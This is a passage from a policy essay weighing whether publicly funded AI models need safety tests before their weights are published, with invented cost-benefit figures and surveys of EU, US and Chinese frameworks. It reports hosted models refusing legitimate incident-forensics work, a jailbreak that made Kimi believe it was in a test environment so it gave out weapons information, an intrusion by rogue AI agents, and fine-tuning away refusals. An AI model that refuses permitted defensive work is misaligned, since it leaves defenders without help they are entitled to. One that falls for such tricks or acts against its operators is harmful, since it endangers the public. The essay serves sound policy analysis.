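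Open weights give Europe only partial independence from foreign developers. Baker notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. A European agency can run one of them without the Chinese government's permission, but it may know little about the training data and lack the expertise to maintain the model if its developer stops. She therefore wants Europe to build its own models, and to plan how it would stop using any model it adopts that isn't developed collaboratively. If a gate slowed those European projects, some users would presumably choose a Chinese model that no European funder had tested. How much this weakens the case for a gate depends on marginal risk.

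Some advocates of open weights accept testing as a condition of release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to protect American AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The plan assumes that a model can be capable enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, though the institute admits that the range of capability meeting both conditions may be narrow.

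### Many examiners instead of one

After an open release, thousands of people can try things that a small team testing the model for a few weeks before release did not think of. The signatories of the July letter expect these users to find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. Baker argues that closed systems hide mistakes and turn security into "a matter of faith in a brand".

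The comparison with software gives only limited support for open release. Huxiu's commentator points out that a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Outsiders mostly have to test the model, and they can do much of that through a hosted service. Access to the weights still allows deeper tests, including tampering tests.

Repair is the larger problem. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but a person who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to update.

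CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* shows how little outside examiners can do. Mindgard, a security company, got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a test environment. The model produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the story. A prompt reply would have helped only future versions, because Moonshot could not withdraw the copies people already had.

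Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter a few days later. He doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest here, as do many of the letter's signatories. According to Willison, the company says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

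A staged release, which gives the weights to a few outside groups first, could provide a funder with some of the benefit of many examiners before the weights are published irreversibly. These groups would miss faults that the wider public would find, and any of them could leak the weights. But a fault they did find could still change the decision to publish.

### Defenders who need their own models

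The best evidence for this argument came from Hugging Face in July 2026. After an AI-driven intrusion into its systems, which OpenAI later traced to its own agents, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

They first tried leading commercial models through hosted services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused "a large part of that work".

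Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. With AI doing the analysis, the team finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data and the credentials it referred to never left the company's systems. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun its forensic work with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

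Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned that rules that restrict legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

Hosted services could serve defenders better without anyone publishing weights. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the breach, and Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued for this kind of controlled access rather than removing safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But trusted access would still have required the company to send stolen credentials to an outside firm in the middle of an attack,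 and the company got it too late for the first days of the investigation.

The timing also suggests that a short delay could do more harm here than in replication studies. Z.AI had launched GLM-5.2 only the month before, so a three-month test would have made it unavailable to Hugging Face in July. The investigators would have needed an older open model, which might have done the job less well or might have been adequate. However, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident", and those who follow that advice will seldom depend on a newly released model.

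GLM-5.2 is a company's general-purpose model. Few models trained on public compute would be much use in a similar emergency, because an investigator has little need for a translation model or one trained on crop diseases. The defensive argument applies best to a public project that aims to build a strong cybersecurity model, but a funder would also have the most reason to test that kind of model before release.

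## The case for testing before weights are published

The case for testing a cybersecurity model before release requires only that the model might be dangerous and that nobody could do much about it afterwards.

### What a late test can still change

Developers can repair or withdraw a hosted model after a problem comes to light, but can change only future versions of an open-weight one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that developers cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model, so they may never learn that someone is misusing a copy. Supporters of open weights don't seriously dispute this. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both backed the July letter, warn in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight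 AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

Testing can change who gets an open-weight model only if it happens before the weights are published. A developer can withdraw a hosted model the day testers discover that it gives real help with making a toxin, even six months after release. With an open-weight model, the government could still warn laboratory suppliers, but anyone who had the file would keep a working copy.

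This is the argument from irreversibility. It shows when a test is most useful, but not that any particular model is worth testing.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and that copies soon spread across the internet. The stakes were fairly low because the missing test was for toxicity, meaning offensive or abusive output.

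Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that Microsoft's policy required a safety board to approve every model before publication. The researchers forgot to get this approval. A compute programme that only writes a testing requirement into its terms would likewise rely on a university group to remember it during the last busy weeks of a project.

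In a more serious case, people discovered after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Testing before release could have led the developers to change the model, but only if someone had thought to test for this ability.

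A developer can usually prevent much more later harm by withdrawing a hosted model than by removing an open-weight model from the main download sites, but the difference is one of degree. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo the harm people have already done with it, and they keep what they learned from it. Removing an open-weight model from those sites at least keeps it from some casual users.

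### The state's share of the responsibility

One can argue that a state shares responsibility for the release of a model trained on public compute, because it paid for the training. A company that trains a model on its own machines decides for itself whether to publish it.

Özcan and colleagues come close to this view in *Beyond the Binary*. They group funders with developers as "Builders & Enablers" because funders supply the capital and infrastructure that make a model possible. But they ask public funders to pay for research on safeguards and on better ways to evaluate releases, and do not propose attaching a condition to computing time. The Manhattan Institute plan does attach independent evaluation to a state benefit, but that benefit is protection from antitrust law.

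The case for testing before release is strongest where the compute programme asked for the publication, because the programme then shares responsibility for it. NAIRR selects a project, supplies the computing time and expects the group to make its products public, so it can hardly treat the release of the weights as the researchers' private decision. EuroHPC is less responsible when it gives a start-up GPU hours and asks only for a report. The US Department of Energy is less responsible still when a company pays the full cost of a proprietary allocation.

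States also pay for chemistry degrees and motorways, and few people hold them responsible for every crime that these help someone commit. A funder's responsibility depends on whether it could foresee the harm and could have done something reasonable about it. Paying for the training therefore gives the state a duty to take some care. Whether that care should include a test depends on how likely the danger is and what the test would cost.

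### What Amodei wants

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of mandatory testing. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", though critics often describe him as an opponent of open weights. He also rejected a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, writing that it would protect his company from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

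He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger he thinks is the same whether or not weights are open. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will pursue aims their developers did not intend. He accepts the argument from irreversibility and thinks open weights may make this second danger worse. He proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wants the tests to settle whether open models are riskier. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

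His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, makes a similar point about ransomware attacks on hospitals in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He thinks Delangue overstates how much open models help defenders, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

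Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June, proposes that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to the developer's global revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to aviation regulation and notes that the government could "block or reverse" a deployment, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's rival proposal could not block one. For open weights, only the power to block is much use. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but an order to delete downloaded weights would reach very few of the people who have them.

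Few publicly trained models would fall under these rules. They apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, so they would not cover a university, however large its model. In his July statement, Amodei also welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. A funder can use his argument but cannot claim that he supports testing every model trained on its machines.

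He has had little success in Washington so far. On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that its voluntary review would leave out Chinese open-weight models too. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described this as a setback for him.

### Deferring a release until it is safe

*Beyond the Binary*, written by Özcan and colleagues in July 2025 and reissued as a preprint in February 2026, argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. This requirement is stricter than Anthropic's framework, under which the government would need to find a significant risk before it blocked a model. If a test is inconclusive, the weights would stay private under the first rule but could be released under the second.

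They expect most models to remain open. For a model above a safety threshold that would still be useful to science, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights. Developers would have to pay to build and maintain these arrangements. Some future models might not fit any tier, and the paper's position on those is that "if a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all."

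This standard is hard to apply literally. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A funder that demanded proof of safety might never release anything, so it would have to specify how much evidence is enough.

Özcan and colleagues also answer the July letter's demand that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they don't accept this as evidence of safety, because the models keep improving. If the first clear demonstration of harm comes from published weights, those weights can no longer be made private.

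### When a gate is worth its cost

Irreversibility has to be weighed against the other things a funder cares about. For a gate that blocks any model that fails its test, the condition is:

**p · s · (1 − r) · H > C + f · (1 − p) · V**

The left side is the harm the gate is expected to prevent, and the right side is the losses it is expected to cause. The values below are invented. H, C and V can be in any unit, provided all three use the same one.

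| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| s | Chance that the test detects a dangerous model | 0.6 |
| r | Share of the harm that withdrawal after release would prevent | 0 for open weights, 0.8 for a hosted release |
| H | Net harm from releasing a dangerous model | 1,000 |
| C | Cost of testing and delay | 3 |
| f | Chance that the test wrongly fails a safe model | 0.05 |
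| V | Value lost when the gate blocks a safe release | 100 |

Suppose 1,000 models are tested before release. Twenty are dangerous, and the test catches 12 of them. Each of those 12 would have done 1,000 units of harm if its weights had been published, so testing prevents 12,000 units of harm. In the same units, testing all the models is a loss of 3,000, and wrongly failing 49 of the 980 safe models is a loss of 100 each, or 4,900. Testing therefore prevents 12 units of harm per model for a loss of 7.9, so it is worthwhile.

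The gate costs the same for hosted releases, but developers could have prevented 80% of the harm without it by withdrawing the dangerous models. The gate therefore prevents only 2.4 units of harm per model, which is less than it costs.

Even among open-weight models, about four in five of those that fail the test are safe. A research group whose model fails would have good reason to suspect a mistake, and its funder would need to give it a way to appeal.

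The values are invented and don't describe any real model, but varying each one while holding the others fixed shows how far it could move before the answer changed. The gate is worthwhile as long as withdrawal would prevent less than about 34% of the harm. The chance that the model is dangerous must be at least 1.3% to justify a gate on open weights, and at least 6.4% to justify one on hosted releases. If the plant pathologists' crop-disease model had only a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the gate would prevent 3 units of harm, but its downsides would amount to almost 8.

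H is the hardest number to agree on, and it can outweigh the others. Testing before release isn't justified for either kind of release if H is below about 660, and is justified for both if H is above about 3,300. Whether the model can be withdrawn affects the answer only between those two figures. Someone who thinks a model might help cause a pandemic will choose a very large H and conclude that almost everything needs testing. H is also a net figure, so it shrinks if attackers could do nearly as much with existing open models.

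The condition changes if the programme requires a test but lets the researchers decide what to do about the result. If q is the chance that they withhold a model after it fails, the harm prevented and the safe releases lost are both multiplied by q, while the burden of testing stays at 3. With the invented numbers for open weights, this weaker requirement is worthwhile if q · (12 − 4.9) is greater than 3, which means q must be above about 0.42. A funder could reasonably choose it for researchers it trusts to act on a failed test, though they would be under pressure from the open-science rule to publish.

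The calculation also supports a staged release like Z.AI's, with a safety test required just before the weights are published, because testing is much more valuable at that step than before a hosted service opens.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

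Open-weight models put commercial pressure on the leading American companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. They are also often much cheaper. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies called for a slower pace just then. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also think the companies' worries about safety are genuine.

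Sacks's version of the charge does not fit Anthropic's proposal well, because the revenue and spending limits would exempt most start-ups. A more convincing, narrower version is that a rule treating open and closed models alike would still burden large open-weight developers more. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter to the service and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model has to change the model itself because users can remove a filter. This extra burden comes from the developer's loss of control over the model, which is also the argument for testing, so Anthropic could be right about the rule even if it benefits from it.

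People can check the argument for testing before release whatever the motives of those who make it, and some who accept it have a commercial interest in publishing weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published a risk policy with three levels in December 2026, which ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is less capable than the best existing open-weight model. If the model matches or exceeds that one but is still behind the world's most advanced models, DeepSeek must first test it with its safeguards removed and consider a staged release. It must not publish the weights of a model at or beyond the global frontier unless it can show an adequate margin of safety.

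DeepSeek would judge its own models under this policy, and it might use safety as an excuse if it wanted to keep its best model private and charge for it. But DeepSeek has a history of releasing open weights, so it has little to gain from making them look dangerous.

Anyone can check that published weights are hard to withdraw, but estimates of how often models are dangerous (p) and how much harm they could do (H) depend partly on tests that companies run themselves and do not fully disclose. A company's motives therefore matter more for these estimates. A funder should be wary of taking them from a company that sells a competing model, or of letting that company choose the threshold. Von Thun would rather have legislators define the duties, as the EU did in its AI Act. A compute programme could likewise have a public body set the threshold and choose testers who have no stake in whether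 the model is released.

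## The case for testing only the most capable models

Requiring a safety test for every model trained on public compute would mostly delay translation tools and crop-disease models. With the invented numbers above, a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous was worth testing, but one with a 0.5% chance was not. People who take the middle view would therefore require tests only for models above a capability threshold and let most projects publish their weights without asking anyone.

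Amodei's proposal, DeepSeek's policy and EU law all work roughly this way, though nobody wrote them with public compute in mind. They use different measures, so a funder would test quite different projects depending on which one it copied.

### Compute, capability or subject

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A public compute programme is even better placed to estimate it, since it allocates the GPU hours and knows roughly how many operations they allow.

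But a model's abilities don't all come from the project's own computing. Tower, for example, is an existing model trained on only 20 billion more tokens. That training took around 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Another group could train a much stronger open-weight model on a library of virology papers with almost as little computing, and a compute threshold would miss it. A fixed threshold also misses more each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

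A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do, so it can catch a small model that is unexpectedly good at something dangerous and let through a large one that isn't. However, researchers can't tell whether their model crosses the threshold until they have trained it.

Another option is to choose models for testing by subject area, as the dual-use biology rules do. A programme could require a test for any model trained on virology or on code for breaking into computers, and applicants would know in advance whether the requirement applied to them. But a general model that learned virology from ordinary web pages would be exempt, while a model that only recognises leaf rust in photographs might have to be tested.

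| Threshold | What it catches | What it misses | When a project knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models trained from scratch | Cheap additions to strong existing models, and small specialist models | At application, from the GPU hours requested |
| Measured capability | Any model that does well on a dangerous task in the test | Abilities that the testers didn't look for or couldn't bring out | After training, or late in it |
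| Subject area | Specialist models in listed fields | General models that learned the subject incidentally | At application, from the training data and purpose |

A rule can take into account both how much computing was used to train a model and what data it was trained on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

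### The European threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

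Open-source developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their model, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, and releasing such a model openly doesn't exempt them from testing it.

The exemption also depends on the licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only non-commercial use, which EuroHPC accepted from the winners of its Large AI Grand Challenge. A winner's model could therefore meet EuroHPC's openness condition without counting as open source under the Act.

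Hardly any model trained on public compute would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus, the Swiss 70-billion-parameter model, on about 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Apertus is among the largest models anyone has trained on a public machine. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so a single H100 would need roughly seven million hours to reach the threshold. EuroHPC's fast track for small firms allows at most 50,000 GPU hours, and the four Grand Challenge winners had eight million between them.

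A funder that adopted the European threshold would therefore test almost no models for now, though Britain's planned twentyfold expansion could change that. A lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, would cover Apertus and exclude most university projects, but it would also exclude the virology example.

The Act does not distinguish between public and private computing. It exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a group that offers its model to breeders and agricultural advisers could hardly rely on that exemption. The Act also does not require developers to get official permission before publishing. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but with open weights, the order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

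### Distance from the frontier

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI chose a threshold that rises as the best models improve. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* covers only open-weight, general-purpose models whose abilities in dangerous subjects approach or match the best in the world. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models that surpass the best closed models, standard tests for those that equal them, and simplified checks for those well below them. They leave out the danger of a model escaping human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

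For models within this scope, they set the safety margin by considering four things together:

- **Enabling capability** is what the model could do at its worst, after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause the harm. The people range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organisations with as much expertise and hardware as the developer.
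- **Deployment environment** is where and under what supervision people run the model. With open weights, that could be a hospital or an unregulated personal project.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society could absorb the harm, which depends for instance on whether companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

A model is over the threshold when its capability, the threats and the environment outweigh society's resilience. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country but not in another. This makes the threshold difficult to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download anywhere.

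Publishing a model's weights makes both the threats and the environment worse. Weak attackers benefit from strong ones, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model, and they want the triggers for testing set more conservatively too.

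The framework does not specify how much lower. It calls for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, which a compute programme could not write into the terms of an allocation without leaving applicants to guess. Z.AI would also be applying the framework to its own releases. A funder could more easily use the comparison with existing models, because developers already run general benchmarks and publish the scores.

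A relative threshold moves quickly, though. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open Chinese models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten in 2025. A model that needed full testing in January might need only a light check by autumn, even though it is just as capable. This is sensible if others have released models with the same ability in the meantime. But each release also raises the baseline for the next, and Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when every release looks acceptable. They suggest that developers review their thresholds periodically.

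Restricting tests to general-purpose models creates a different gap, because it excludes specialist models, such as a model that designs proteins very well but can't hold a conversation. Public compute programmes support a lot of specialist science, so a funder would need to add a threshold based on subject area to cover these models.

### Opening a model in steps

Under the middle view, a model above the threshold need not stay private. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone and must hold back those in the red zone. For models in the yellow zone between them, developers can offer a hosted service while they assess the weights, let approved researchers download the model, or widen access gradually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

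This reduces the harm from setting the threshold in the wrong place. A group whose harmless model falls in the yellow zone loses some time and users, but vetted researchers can start working with the model. If the model is dangerous, the group has a chance to find out before the last step.

OpenAI tried a different kind of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it thought people might use to produce fake news. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two computer science graduates had published a replica of the largest version. A staged release delays access to a capability only until somebody else trains a similar model, which might take a few months for a general chatbot and might never happen for a university model.

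Staged release also needs an end point. If the terms of an allocation allowed "vetted access first" without a date or criterion for moving to full release, a cautious university could keep a model at that stage for years. A funder could make publication the default after, say, six months unless a tester has found a specific danger.

### Tests in exchange for a benefit

Under the Manhattan Institute plan, the most capable developers would come forward themselves to get antitrust protection. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Only companies that accepted it would take on the scheduled releases and evaluations, so nobody would need to measure every model in the country to find the most capable developers.

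The plan's release schedule and its evaluation could conflict. A company whose model fails a test in February, with a release due in March, would be tempted to publish a weaker model that passes easily, and weak models would not win customers back from Chinese developers, which is the point of the plan. As evidence on safety, the plan cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. That is a good reason to prefer the American models in a hosted service, but much weaker evidence about the safety of weights that an attacker can fine-tune.

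Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the federal government announce performance and safety criteria and pay American developers that deliver an open-weight model meeting them. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants agencies to build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models, by favoring secure American ones when they buy AI.

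Neither plan covers computing time, but a public compute programme could use the same structure more easily than either, because it already has a list of applicants and a description of what each intends to train.

### Washington's review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In the second half of the year, Americans argued over the threshold for review, which few people had seen.

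On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. During a review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them once released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption with three unnamed sources.

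The exemption looked temporary from the start, because officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the government would include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. If so, officials had moved in under two weeks from a rule based on how a developer releases a model to the middle view, a rule based on what the model can do.

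Voluntary review was never likely to cover the open models that most worried Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

A more basic problem with the secrecy was that developers could not plan around a threshold they could not read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in Mitchell's article that the government may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. A compute programme could apply the same distinction by publishing its threshold and procedure but keeping the test questions private, so that nobody could train a model to fail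 them on purpose.

The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, so outsiders could not check whether it had made the change WIRED described. Attention then moved to self-regulation, and on 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its chair, Jay Clayton, warned after its first meeting that people can use released open-source models for "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. As of early December, the accord's signatories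 were due to hire auditors by the end of the year and convene an oversight committee by 31 January, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported.

None of the reported terms mention public compute. They apply to companies that build frontier models, and the government's testers would struggle to test universities' models as well. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the federal testing centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The federal centre also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

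### Bills in Congress and the report on Chinese models

The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Saxena reported that the bill would set developers' obligations according to what their systems can do. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explained that the draft's binding duties applied to developers that built the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a model, these developers would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had found. A university would be exempt however capable its model was.

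Other parts of the draft are more relevant to public compute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. The Energy Department, NSF and the national standards institute would set it up, and the first two already run the main American public compute programmes. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, ten times its present budget. The centre would be a natural place to send a publicly trained model, though none of the reported provisions would require this.

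The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor, says it would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to the use of American open models and to publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries. Those assessments would cover safeguards against misuse and threats involving biological or chemical weapons. His account mentions neither testing American open models before release nor public compute. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would exempt "fully open-source" models from its disclosure rules, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*.

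A congressional report from November mentions public compute. The Republican chairmen of two House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models since April, when they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Their report made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance.

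To fix this, the committees proposed a "national American open-weight initiative". According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it would offer developers public compute, common facilities for evaluating their models, and a legal way to use leading American models in training their own. The initiative would combine state-funded training with state-supported testing, but neither news account mentions a rule that a model must pass testing before release. Access to frontier models would also make a compute threshold less reliable, because a model that learns from the outputs of a better one can be much more capable than its training compute suggests.

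The timing is poor for all of these. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so the two chairs who wrote the report will lose those posts in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

### Finding the models above the threshold

A capability threshold is meant to exempt most projects from testing, but applying it seems to require the same test. Nobody can be sure that a model is below the threshold until someone has measured it, and if every group has to do that, the middle view becomes a requirement to test every model.

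A funder can get around this by using one threshold to decide who needs a full test and another to decide who may publish. The EU similarly uses compute to pick out models and then requires their developers to evaluate them. A compute programme could ask applicants about dangerous training data, as the biology rules suggest. It could also ask which existing model they will start from and how many operations they plan. During training, groups could run a short automated test on saved copies of the unfinished model. Only models that raised concern in the application or the short test would need the full test.

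Using a quick screen to choose which models get the full test could more than double the net gain in the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers. Testing all 1,000 models prevented 12,000 units of harm at a cost of 7,900, for a net gain of 4,100. Suppose instead that a screen costs 0.1 per model and flags 100 models, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. The full test then catches 60% of those 18, preventing 10,800 units of harm. Screening costs 100, the full tests cost 300, and wrongly failing about four safe models costs 410, so the net gain is 9,990.

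The screen doesn't have to be very good. It would still beat testing everything if the 100 models it flagged included only nine of the 20 dangerous ones. It could also flag many more safe models. If it flagged 300 models, including the same 18 dangerous ones, the net gain would be 8,390. A funder can therefore set a low trigger for the full test, as Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend for open weights. Testing everything becomes the better choice only if each dangerous release would do more than about 5,900 units of harm, almost six times the assumed figure. Someone mainly worried about pandemics may well expect that much harm.

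These figures assume that the screen and the full test make unrelated mistakes. But a model that performs poorly on a short test because nobody asked the right question may perform poorly on a longer one for the same reason. The application questions can also miss a dangerous model, because researchers can answer them honestly without knowing what their model will learn. A group training a chemistry model to find safer solvents might answer no to every question. The model might fall far below any compute threshold and score badly on general benchmarks, yet still be good at designing poisons. A programme could catch some of these cases by testing a random sample of the models its screen had cleared, which would also show how often the screen was wrong.

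## What a test before release can and cannot show

Whichever models a programme picks for testing, its decisions can only be as good as the full test. The calculations so far used an invented figure of 60% for the share of dangerous models this test catches. Nobody knows the real share, but experiments since 2025 give some idea of what would raise or lower it.

### Why testers have to modify the model

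Testing only the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss would have been misleading, because a tester could have mistaken its refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. One of OpenAI's benchmarks asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI estimates that human experts would score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it scored above the estimate for experts.

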